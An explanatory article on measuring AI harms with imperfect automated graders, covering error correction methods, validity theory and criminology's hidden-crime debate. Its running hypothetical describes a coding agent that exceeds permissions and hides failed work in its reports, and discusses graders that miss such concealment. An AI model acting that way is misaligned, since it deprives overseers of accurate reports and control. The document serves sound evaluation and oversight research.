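Dobi and colleagues built a system at Pinterest that estimates the share of views going to content that violates a given policy. It has run daily for more than a year. Each day, it draws a random sample in which widely seen and risky-looking items are more likely to be selected. A language model labels the sample, and the system then weights each item to correct for the uneven selection. The share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as with sampling by views alone, depending on the policy.

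Pinterest keeps the actual error rates secret, but Dobi and colleagues report how the models compare with a single trained reviewer who is not a policy expert, with both scored against labels settled by experts. On one policy, Claude Opus 4.6 caught a share of violations 14.0 percentage points lower than the human reviewer did, and its false-positive rate was 2.7 points lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4.0 points more than the reviewer, with a false-positive rate 3.3 points higher. A majority vote of three model calls caught 5.0 points fewer, with a false-positive rate 2.7 points lower. On a second policy, the majority vote performed almost the same as the human reviewer.

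These comparisons also set a minimum for the human reviewer's false-positive rate. A false-positive rate can't be negative, so if a model's rate is 2.7 points lower, the reviewer's must be at least 2.7%. At that rate, false positives would far outnumber true ones in any measurement of a violation that occurs in 0.1% of views. The rate may well be lower on ordinary content, because a test set can contain an unusual number of difficult cases. This is why Dobi and colleagues estimate error rates on a sample drawn in the same way as the daily one. They also found that the model's false positives were rarely innocuous, and that most were close to what the policy forbids.

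Missed cases can be a bigger problem when the grader has to follow a long interaction. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program generated test conversations with five to nine customer turns, and people read the full transcripts to find faults. In one batch, they found nine recurring problems, of which the automated system had caught two (22%, 95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, none of which the automated gate had flagged. The pooled estimate of the share caught is about 18%.

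According to the paper's numbering, the first batch is part of the second, in which the gate flagged nothing, so the two catches probably came from another part of the system. The batches also count different things, and Zhang and colleagues treat the 18% as only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

The language model flagged far more suspected bugs than the gate did, writing notes about them in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or order confirmation. But the model's scoring scheme had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The scores had no effect on the gate, which was programmed to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. The figure of one in five therefore measures the whole monitoring system and is only weak evidence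 of how well a language model can spot faults. It is also unclear how many of the 125 notes were correct, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure the false-positive rate.

The system was better at catching faults that were visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, than faults that depended on earlier turns. In one scenario, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. The grader has to check the allergy against items chosen earlier to detect the danger. A grader with this weakness will undercount some kinds of harm much more than others, and will make an agent whose faults build up over several turns look safer than one whose faults are obvious at once.

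The human count was probably too low as well. When two people independently labelled 80 of the conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had missed a real defect.

### Why a silent grader cannot be corrected

Zhang and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to a grader with a sensitivity of about 20%. If the grader flagged 10% of conversations, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on the exact sensitivity and on where the false-positive rate fell between 0% and 5%. They present this as an illustration, because they measured sensitivity per recurring problem and the formula needs it per conversation.

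The formula can't give a useful estimate for the batch in which the gate flagged nothing. The apparent rate is zero, so the formula gives zero or a negative number, although people found 23 defects. Multiplying the apparent rate by a correction factor would also give zero. If the gate can never flag this kind of defect, its output is the same however many defects there are. Its sensitivity and false-positive rate are then both zero, and the formula divides zero by zero.

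A lack of flags can still be good evidence if the company knows that the grader catches most oversteps. If a grader catches 90% of oversteps and flags none in 1,000,000 tasks, the agent almost certainly oversteps very rarely. But the company can only learn that rate from oversteps it has found in some other way, for example by having people read tasks that the grader did not flag.

### Alternatives to Rogan–Gladen

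Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects a grader's average without estimating its sensitivity or false-positive rate. People label a random sample of the cases, and the researchers compare the grader's average on that sample with the average of the human labels. Suppose a grader flags 10% of 100,000 conversations. In a random sample of 1,000, it flags 11% while people find a violation in 6%. The grader is 5 percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected rate for all the conversations is 5%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader less weight when its labels are less informative.

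Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the grader is perfect. They also simulated sets of 2,000 cases, with human labels for 1% to 10% of them. When the grader was right only 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen confidence intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

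The methods differed almost as much on real data. Chen and colleagues used between 414 and 494 human votes on each of three pairs of chatbots, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders, and repeatedly treated a random 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. The 90% intervals for a chatbot's win rate averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. A win rate can only lie between 0% and 100%, so the Rogan–Gladen intervals are almost useless. Using the raw grader labels was worse still, because in three of the six combinations of grader and chatbot pair, the interval never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits.

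The simulations covered true rates between 10% and 90%, and rare harms are much harder to measure. If people label 200 of the coding agent's tasks, the sample has only an 18% chance of containing any oversteps. Labelling more tasks would help, but using the grader as well would add little. If it has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, even the best weighting of its labels would make the variance of the estimate only about 7% lower than that of a simple hand count.

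### Error rates that change from one model to another

Measuring a grader's error rates once and reusing them for every new system saves money on human labels, but it assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes on each system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested that assumption on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. It compared the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as judged by two larger ones.

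Fiedler measures a grader's quality with Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags at random. It is also the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen correction, so any mistake about the error rates is divided by J and becomes ten times as large when J is 0.1.

On biology questions, one of the graders, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Fiedler's estimates of its lead varied widely with the method:

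| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting the raw result with shared error rates made it much worse and put the wrong model ahead with apparent confidence. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead, but its interval did not contain the true lead.

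Checking whether the error rates match does not fully solve the problem. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in J was small enough to be chance. Yet the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The check also requires human labels for each model, so sharing error rates saves much less labelling.

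Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that error rates vary. GPT-5.2 agreed with people 82% of the time when they preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 64% when they preferred Claude Opus 4 to Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from fewer than 50 labelled comparisons, so some of the difference may be noise.

Neither study looked at harmful behaviour, but the coding agent shows how a small systematic error could distort a measure of it. Suppose the company measures a false-positive rate of 1% on its current agent, then releases a new version that explains its work differently. If the new style raises the false-positive rate to 1.1%, the corrected rate of overstepping doubles, even though the new version oversteps no more often than the old one.

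### Regressions on under-recorded data

Researchers often use regression, which estimates how much one quantity changes with another, to study the causes and effects of harmful events. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues worked out how errors in police-recorded crime affect the results. They first compared police figures for property crime in 42 police force areas in England and Wales with estimates from a victim survey. On average, the police recorded 34.7% of the number estimated from the survey. They also compared police figures for homicide in 48 American states with death records, and the police figures averaged 89.3% of the number in those records.

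In both cases, the errors were larger where there was more crime, and a multiplicative model fitted the data better than a constant offset. The share of crimes recorded also varied between areas, with a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points for property crime and 17 for homicide. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits because the survey and the death records also contain errors.

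The effect on a regression depends on which variable the recorded figures are used for. The slope in a simple regression of Y on X is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. If the records capture only a fraction u of X, the covariance is multiplied by u and the variance by u², so the slope is divided by u. Suppose each overstep by the coding agent leads to 0.1 extra support calls, but the log contains only one overstep in twenty. The company will then find 2 extra calls per logged overstep. If it treats the log as a full count, it will overestimate the effect by a factor of 20.

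When the under-recorded figure is the outcome, the estimated slope is too small instead of too large, because it is multiplied by u. If customers suffer one extra overstep for every 1,000 tasks they run, the logged count will rise by only 0.05 per 1,000 tasks.

Random variation in the recorded share adds noise to X and pulls the slope towards zero, which may partly offset the inflation from under-recording. It can also distort the slopes of other variables, even those measured perfectly. In the data that Pina-Sánchez and colleagues used, areas with more property crime also had more perceived disorder, and both were associated with greater worry about crime. If the crime figures are noisy, the slope for disorder will include some of the effect of crime.

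Taking logarithms can remove much of the problem, because log(uX) = log(u) + log(X). Under-recording then becomes a constant offset, which changes the intercept but not the slope. This works best when recorded crime is the outcome, because the slopes are then unbiased even if the recorded share varies between areas, as long as that variation is unrelated to the other variables. When recorded crime is the explanatory variable, logarithms remove the effect of consistent under-recording, but random variation in the recorded share still biases the slope towards zero.

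Logarithms don't help if the recorded share depends on the variable under study. If only large customers have staff who report every fault, the records will contain more oversteps per task for those customers even if the agent behaves identically everywhere. Logarithms also don't correct for false positives, which are added to the count. If the coding agent's oversteps double, the grader's flags rise by only about 8%.

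Researchers rarely know what share of crimes is recorded or how that share varies. *Exploring the Impact of Measurement Error in Police Recorded Crime Rates* (Pina Sanchez, Brunton-Smith and Buil-Gil, 2023) therefore uses sensitivity analysis, which repeats a regression under different assumptions about the error to see whether the conclusion holds. The paper introduces rcme, a software package for doing this with police data.

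## How is the validity of a measure tested?

A company can correct a systematic error only if it knows how its measure differs from the truth. You can check a bathroom scale with an object of known weight, but there is no comparable standard for deception. Psychologists face the same problem when they measure anxiety and intelligence, and since the 1950s they have developed ways to test a measure without a perfect standard. They still disagree about what "valid" means, which affects what evidence a company should collect.

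Suppose the company with the invented coding agent also wants to measure deception, which it defines as telling the user something that conflicts with information the agent has. It gives each agent 200 tasks that go wrong partway through, and a grader marks the final reports that hide the failure. An agent's deception score is the percentage of its reports that the grader marks.

### What makes a measure valid?

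Early testers commonly defined validity as a test's correlation with an outside criterion. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that many psychological qualities have no adequate criterion. They imagined a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when a researcher tells them they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough if the test is only used to predict sweating. But if someone claims the test measures anxiety, a critic can reply that it might measure academic ambition. The critic's explanation becomes less plausible if the scores also match friends' ratings of tenseness and don't correlate with social class or career goals.

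Cronbach and Meehl call the full set of expected relations a nomological network. It connects observable quantities with each other, constructs with observable quantities, and constructs with other constructs. For its deception score, the company might predict that:

- scores rise when the instructions promise a reward for finished work
- agents that researchers have trained to conceal failures score higher than ordinary agents
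- scores have little to do with how often an agent makes honest mistakes

The company can use such relations to estimate how much of the score reflects deception. If the score correlated at 0.40 with the rate of honest mistakes, at least 16% of its variation (0.40 squared) would be irrelevant to deception as the company defines it. If it also correlated at 0.60 with users' reports of being misled, Cronbach and Meehl's method would attribute between 36% (0.60 squared) and 84% of the variation to deception. The lower limit is tentative because users' reports also reflect things other than deception.

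When a prediction fails, the problem may be the deception score, the other measure or the theory that connects them. People also have to accept the same theory before the evidence can persuade them all. Cronbach and Meehl describe two researchers, one who takes aggressiveness to mean overt assault and one who also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test works may convince the first that it does not.

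In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Samuel Messick (1995) argues that people validate the conclusions they draw from a test, not the test itself, because scores depend on who takes the test and in what setting as well as on the questions. Kane (1990) adds in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* that the evidence a conclusion needs depends on its details. US professional standards for testing now define validity similarly, as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use.

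On this view, the company has to validate each conclusion separately. To conclude that its new agent deceives less than the old one, it mainly needs a grader that makes similar errors on both. To conclude that the agent can report on its own work without supervision, it also needs evidence that the test tasks resemble real ones, that the agent behaves the same way outside the test, and that the company's limit is low enough to protect customers.

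Messick also counts the consequences of testing as evidence about validity. If the company rejects an agent because the grader mistakes its short reports for concealment, that bad consequence comes from a flaw in the measure. If the agent really does hide more failures, whether to reject it is a policy question.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) reject much of this in *The Concept of Validity*. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. The company would therefore have to show that agents differ in some real property, and that this property causes the hidden failures the grader marks. But the failures may not share a cause. One agent might hide failures because its training rewarded reports that looked complete, and another because it lost track of an error message. The score would then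 not measure any single attribute, even if it predicted customer complaints well.

The accounts conflict over whether validity comes in degrees and whether it depends on how a score is used. In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, Messick (1990) writes that validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none". In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom and his colleagues call a test valid if and only if it is true that its scores measure the attribute, which rules out degrees. On Messick's view, the deception score can be valid for comparing two versions of an agent and invalid for approving either of them. On Borsboom's view, the score is valid if it measures deception, whatever the company uses it for.

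Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects to people using the word "validity" both for what a score means and for whether to act on it, two concerns he considers incompatible. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, defends the testing standards for combining them in a single concept.

Kane's approach is the most practical for a company deciding whether to release an agent, because it shows which evidence is missing. Borsboom's question about causes is still worth asking, because if hidden failures have several causes, training that removes one cause will lower the score but leave the others in place.

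### Kinds of evidence

The easiest check is to ask other people whether a measure looks reasonable. Wallach and colleagues call this face validity and treat it as one of seven sources of evidence. In their example, researchers use a list of demeaning phrases to count how many appear in a model's output, and a colleague notices that the list leaves out common slurs. Because this check is subjective, Wallach and colleagues recommend adding less subjective evidence.

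#### Coverage of the domain

A measure should cover the whole construct. The company's test includes only tasks that fail, so it misses an agent that exaggerates its successes or invents a reason for an unnecessary change. Messick calls this construct underrepresentation. The opposite fault is construct-irrelevant variance, in which something outside the construct affects the scores, such as a grader's dislike of short reports. He believes every assessment has some of both.

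Researchers test coverage by defining the domain and checking how well the items sample it. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities listed in the EU's AI Act. Of the questions relevant to the act, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

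The number of items on each topic also affects validity. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2026), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues count 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions in MMLU, a widely used knowledge benchmark. A simple average therefore gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, although nobody has shown that law is a better indicator of general ability.

#### Agreement with a criterion

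The company can ask a panel of engineers to read a sample of reports and compare their verdicts with the grader's. Raw agreement can mislead when deception is rare. If the panel finds it in 1% of reports, a grader that never marks anything agrees with the panel 99% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

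For the silent grader, the observed and expected agreement are both 99%, so kappa is zero.

#### Prediction of later events

Another way to validate a test is to check whether it predicts something that happens later, such as misbehaviour after release. The test does not have to resemble what it predicts. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test with blocks, which may predict something an employer cares about even if the employer doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks.

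Successful prediction is weaker evidence about what the score means. The company's deception score might predict complaints because badly trained agents both hide failures and annoy customers in other ways.

#### Differences between known groups

If two groups are expected to differ on a construct, a valid measure should show the difference. Cronbach and Meehl cite a scale of attitudes to the church, which its creators tested by comparing churchgoers with people who did not go. The scale was meant to measure something deeper than attendance, so attendance was not the criterion, but finding no difference would have seriously weakened the case for the scale's validity. A perfect split would also have been suspicious, because the two groups' attitudes should overlap.

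The company could train a copy of its agent to conceal failures and check whether the copy scores higher on the measure than the original. If it doesn't, there is serious reason to doubt the measure. A higher score is only modest evidence that the measure works, because deliberately trained concealment may be cruder and easier to spot than concealment that arises by accident.

Changing the conditions for a single group can be just as informative. Cronbach and Meehl mention studies in which examiners told people either to tell the truth or to make themselves look good to an employer. If such instructions change the scores a lot, the scores reveal little about typical behaviour. Coaching offers a similar test. If it raises an agent's honesty score, the rise is genuine when the agent also becomes more honest at work, but when only the score improves, the test is a poor measure of honesty.

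Researchers can also look at how each score came about. Observers of a mathematics test may find that many students misread the question, which changes what a low score means. If the company reads the reports its grader marked, it may find that some agents never received the error message they supposedly hid.

#### Sameness of meaning across models and languages

A score should mean the same thing for every group the company compares, a property called measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues describe each item with an equation:

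score on an item = α + λ × level of the construct + noise

Here α is the item's baseline and λ is how strongly the score responds to the construct. If either differs between groups, two systems with the same level of the construct will tend to get different scores. Suppose an agent hides failures in 5% of its reports in both English and Indonesian, but the grader catches 90% of these cases in English and only 60% in Indonesian. The agent will appear to hide failures in 4.5% of English reports and 3% of Indonesian ones.

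Statisticians usually estimate α and λ for each group and test whether they match. This takes far more systems than the few a company normally compares. As a practical substitute, the company can have bilingual engineers label matching reports in both languages, then calculate the grader's error rates for each language.

A language model can get human-like average scores on a questionnaire without responding to its content, so similar averages are not evidence that the scores mean the same thing. Sühr and colleagues discuss studies that gave language models a human personality questionnaire and found human-like scores. Answers run from 1 to 5, and in one reference sample people averaged between 2.89 and 3.66 on the five traits. Many items are reversed, so agreement lowers the score. On a scale with equal numbers of normal and reversed items, a model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on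 half of them and 2 on the rest. Its average is 3, which is within the range of the human averages.

The other participants in a test can also affect what a score means. Caban cites experiments on retail tasks in which an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Success rates were also lower for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than for speakers of Standard American English, and the simulated customers represented AAVE speakers less accurately.

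### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two measures can agree because they reflect the same construct or because they use similar methods. To separate these explanations, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) recommends measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and comparing all the correlations.

Suppose the company studies deception and exceeding permissions in 40 agents. It asks the agents how often they do each of these things, and a grader also looks for both in transcripts. The figures in brackets are reliabilities.

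| | Deception, self-report | Permissions, self-report | Deception, graded | Permissions, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, self-report | (0.85) | | | |
| Permissions, self-report | 0.70 | (0.85) | | |
| Deception, graded | 0.15 | 0.10 | (0.80) | |
| Permissions, graded | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.70 | (0.80) |

Campbell and Fiske first look at the correlation between two measures of the same trait, which should be clearly above zero and large enough to be interesting. Here it is 0.15. With 40 agents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.44, so the measures fail this test. Correcting for random error raises the correlation only to 0.18, so random error does not explain why it is so low.

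The same-trait correlations should also exceed those between measures that share neither trait nor method. They are higher, at 0.15 compared with 0.10, but 40 agents are far too few to establish such a small difference. The same-trait correlations should also exceed those between different traits measured by the same method, but they are much lower, at 0.15 compared with 0.70. Finally, the traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method. With only two traits there is no pattern to compare, which is a good reason to add a third, such as sycophancy.

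The scores therefore mostly reflect the method. An agent that readily admits faults will report both deception and overstepping, while one trained to sound dependable will deny both. A grader that distrusts an agent's style may mark it down on both traits.

We can roughly estimate the size of these effects by assuming that each score is the sum of a trait effect, a method effect and a remainder, that these parts are unrelated, and that both methods measure both traits equally well. Measures of the same trait by different methods then share only the trait effect, which accounts for 15% of the variation. The correlation between measures that share only a method is 0.60 higher than between measures that share neither trait nor method, so the method effect accounts for 60%. The remaining 25% is random error and anything specific to one combination of trait and method.

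The assumption that both methods work equally well may be wrong. The same matrix could arise if the grader were accurate, the two traits really correlated at 0.70, and the self-reports were nearly worthless. To find out, the company would need a third method, such as checking the agents' claims against the computer's record of file changes.

Campbell and Fiske found strong method effects in real data. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated their classmates on several traits and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The two measures of honesty correlated at only 0.12, but the classmates' ratings of honesty correlated at 0.65 to 0.78 with their ratings of poise, courtesy and drive at school. That is almost as high as the reliability of the honesty ratings (0.80) would allow. In another study, officers and their subordinates rated the officers' leadership on 11 variables.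 The agreement between the two groups was higher than the correlations between unrelated measures for only one variable, where it was 0.29.

The methods have to be reasonably independent. Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as ends of a continuum, where reliability is agreement between very similar methods and validity is agreement between very different ones. If the company compares two graders that use the same instructions and underlying model, it is mostly testing reliability, even if it calls one of them the criterion.

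Statisticians have since built models that estimate trait and method effects together. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (2026) reports that these models often fail to reach a solution or to separate traits clearly from methods. The paper proposes using a separate measurement model to remove random error from the correlations, then applying Campbell and Fiske's logic to them.

### When the criterion is flawed too

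Most of these tests compare the proxy with another measure, which may be no more valid. Criminologists had this problem when they checked people's reports of their own offences against police records, which miss many crimes.

A flawed criterion can make a good measure look bad. Suppose 10,000 tasks contain 100 real oversteps, and a panel of engineers finds 70 of them but wrongly labels 20 harmless tasks as oversteps. If the panel's labels are the criterion, a perfect grader that flags exactly the 100 real oversteps appears to catch only 70 of 90, or 78%, and to raise 30 false alarms, which are the real oversteps the panel missed. It would score lower than a grader that copied all the panel's mistakes, which would get a perfect score.

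Cronbach and Meehl reply that a measure can become more trusted than the criterion first used to validate it. People first judged temperature by touch, and scientists took thermometers seriously partly because the readings matched what people felt. Thermometers then gave more regular results than touch did. Different samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and physicists eventually explained why mercury expands. People now trust a thermometer even when a room feels colder than it reads.

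The company could come to trust a grader in the same way. If the grader's flags predict restored backups and security alerts better than the engineers' labels do, the company has reason to prefer the grader where it disagrees with the engineers. But this assumes that the security software and the grader don't miss the same oversteps. If both check for the same commands, the alerts will match the grader's flags even when both are missing oversteps.

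#### Planted cases

The company can also create cases where it knows the answer. It might write 200 transcripts containing oversteps, mix them with real ones and count how many of the 200 the grader flags. If the grader flags 170, its sensitivity on the planted cases is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 89%.

The result applies to real use only if the planted oversteps are as hard to find as natural ones. Suppose 40% of natural oversteps are subtle ones that nobody thought to plant, and the grader catches only 30% of those but 85% of the rest. Its real sensitivity is then 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 30%, or 63%. Deception is harder to plant than overstepping, because a model told to lie may leave different traces from one that lies unprompted.

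Planted oversteps also don't measure the false-positive rate, which matters more when the behaviour is rare. To measure it, the company could run the agent in a test environment where it has permission to do anything, so that every flag for overstepping is false. This works only if the harmless tasks in that environment are as confusing for the grader as those in real use.

#### Latent-class models

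A latent-class model treats the truth about each case as unknown and infers it from the pattern of agreement between several imperfect measures. Suppose two graders never raise false alarms but miss some oversteps. Graders A and B each flag 60 tasks, and 36 of these are flagged by both. If the graders miss oversteps independently, the share of B's flagged tasks that A also flagged estimates A's sensitivity, which is 36/60, or 60%. The 60 tasks that A flagged are then 60% of all oversteps, so there are 100 oversteps, including 16 that neither grader found.

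*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) extends this idea to tests with false positives. The method applies two tests to two populations, which leaves six unknowns: the true rate in each population, and the sensitivity and false-positive rate of each test. In each population, the proportions of cases flagged by both tests, only the first, only the second and neither sum to one, so three of them are independent. The two populations together give six independent proportions, just enough to solve for the unknowns.

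The method assumes that the two populations have different true rates, that each test has the same error rates in both, and that the tests make errors independently once the true status of a case is fixed. With only two tests and two populations, the data cannot be used to check these assumptions, because estimating the rates uses all the available information.

Independence is the least plausible assumption for AI graders, which often come from similar models and may do poorly on the same cases. If both graders in the example miss the same 40 subtle oversteps, they flag the same 60 tasks. A latent-class model will then estimate that there are 60 oversteps and that neither grader makes errors. Pairing a language model with a fixed rule or a human reader makes shared errors less likely.

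A grader looks more sensitive than it is when the graders all miss the same cases or when the planted cases are easy, so the two methods can agree and still be wrong. The latent class model also doesn't establish what its classes represent. If two graders both respond to an evasive tone, the model will estimate how many reports are evasive, and the company may take that to be the number that are deceptive.

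### What reviews of AI benchmarks have found

Reviews from 2025 and 2026 suggest that many AI benchmarks lack the kinds of evidence described above. Yu and colleagues found that only 79 of 210 safety benchmarks (38%) based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Most (143, or 68%) test a single exchange with the model, although harm often develops over a longer interaction. Only 72 (34%) describe the risks they leave out, and 166 (79%) report a simple pass or fail rate as their main result. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative.

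One paper suggests estimating real exposure from benchmark results by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. These topics made up 0.05% and 5.93% of requests in a collection of real conversations. Out of every 100,000 requests of all kinds, the formula therefore gives about 1 unrefused request about self-harm and 900 for sexual content. The paper prints 120 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its figures. The estimate is valid only if the model refuses real requests as often as those in the benchmark.

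Yu and colleagues also built a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. An AI grader agreed exactly with expert judgments on 77% of 30 responses. With so few responses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 88%. The grader did worst when the expert read a meaning beyond the literal words, and these may be the cases where a teenager in trouble needs a good reply.

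The interpretation of a score needs validating as well as the score itself. For suicide attempts that result in injury, the estimated burden of potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that from Claude Sonnet 5, but both models fell below the standard for a good response in 12.5% of cases. The burden differs mainly because the study assigned 59% of use to ChatGPT and 3% to Claude. This difference may help a health authority decide where to act first, but it is not evidence that one model gives worse advice.

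Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. He and three language models coded the papers separately, and their agreement on whether a paper reported such a measure was high (0.834 on a scale where 1 is perfect). They agreed less about whether a paper's statistic suited its design. Caban puts the share with an unsuitable, incomplete or missing statistic at about 80%, but the four coders' figures ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. He chose papers to illustrate particular kinds of failure, so neither share is an estimate for the whole field.

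Caban also proposes a rule of thumb for how validity declines over an evaluation. If a benchmark loses 30% of the valid signal in generating tasks, 20% in simulating users with a model and 25% in grading the results, 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%, remains. Caban presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem, and he could not put a number on the grading stage for any of the five benchmark set-ups he applied it to. The rule is a useful reminder that losses can build up, but validity does not decline in fixed proportions, and an error at one stage can cancel an error at another.

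Psychology has similar gaps. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack (2021) complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

Some researchers have begun to model construct validity in AI benchmarks statistically. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a large set of results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The usual method looks for a few underlying factors that explain why models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. In these data, the dominant factor appeared to be a stand-in for model size. Kearns therefore built a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, allowing for measurement error. Relative to its complexity, it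 fitted the data better than the usual factor models, and it predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than methods based on size and performance alone.

Kearns studied capabilities, but the problem could also affect tests of harmful behaviour. If two deception tests each correlate at 0.80 with model size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.64. This correlation would not be evidence that both tests measure deception, so a company should compare models of similar size, or remove the effect of size before calculating the correlation.

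## What did criminology learn from comparing self-reports with official records?

Criminologists have spent about eighty years comparing two flawed measures of crime. Official records list the crimes that came to the attention of the police and courts. In self-report surveys, people say which crimes they have committed. By the late 1950s, the two measures gave conflicting results on whether poor teenagers commit more crime than rich ones, and criminologists had no measure they trusted enough to settle the matter.

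### The dark figure of crime

France began publishing crime statistics in the 1820s, and the first people to analyse them knew that the figures left out many crimes. One of these analysts, Adolphe Quetelet, assumed that the ratio of known to unknown crimes hardly varied (Kivivuori, 2011, *Discovery of Hidden Crime*). On that assumption, the statistics would still show trends and rankings correctly.

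Later statisticians rejected this assumption. Georg von Mayr pointed out that people's readiness to report crimes varied by place, period and social class. In Finland, which banned alcohol from 1919 to 1932, the criminologist Veli Verkko noted that enforcement of the ban varied across the country, so the recorded offences partly reflected police activity. In 1908 Shigema Oba, a Japanese prosecutor who wrote his dissertation in Germany, named the unrecorded crimes the *Dunkelziffer*, or dark figure, a term still used today.

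In 1931, the criminologist Thorsten Sellin argued that a crime statistic loses value as an index of crime with each step of official procedure between it and the crime, because policies and efficiency change over time. Suppose a city has 1,000 thefts in a year. Victims report 400 of them, the police record 320 and make 60 arrests, and the courts convict 30 people. If prosecutors drop half of their cases the next year, convictions will fall to 15, even if there are still 1,000 thefts and the police still record 320.

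Sellin concluded that crimes known to the police were the best available basis for an index of crime. Britain had collected such figures since 1857, according to the encyclopedia entry *Statistics*, but few scholars of the time saw their value.

Biderman and Reiss (1967), in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime*, divide the participants in this debate into realists and institutionalists. Realists wanted figures that captured as much real crime as possible. Institutionalists held that crime has a valid meaning only in terms of society's organised response to it, and many preferred court figures because a police report may describe something that was not a crime. Biderman and Reiss argue that the main question about any new method is which crimes it selects, not how much unrecorded crime it reveals. A survey that doubles the number of known crimes can still give a distorted picture if most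 of the added crimes are petty.

### The first self-report surveys

Austin Porterfield, a sociologist in Texas, published the first criminological self-report survey in 1943. He examined the court records of 2,049 delinquents in the Fort Worth area and drew up a list of 55 offences. He then asked 337 students at three Texas colleges whether they had committed any of them. Every student had committed at least one, as Thornberry and Krohn recount. The students' offences were as serious as the delinquents', though less frequent. Few of the students had had contact with the authorities.

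The list had 55 offences, so probably few students had committed none of them. If each student had an independent 10% chance of having committed each offence, 99.7% would have committed at least one. The figures for individual offences are more informative. In Kivivuori's account, 8% of the men said they had committed burglary before college and 10% said they had shoplifted.

Porterfield wanted to show that delinquents were not a different kind of person, and he mocked respectable adults who sent other people's children to court. Kivivuori argues that many early surveys had a similar moral purpose. The surveys' methods were often weak. For example, in 1947 James Wallerstein and Clement Wyle reported that 64% of men and 29% of women in a sample of 1,698 adults had committed at least one of 14 felonies. They did not say how many questionnaires they had sent out, so nobody knows how many people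 declined to answer.

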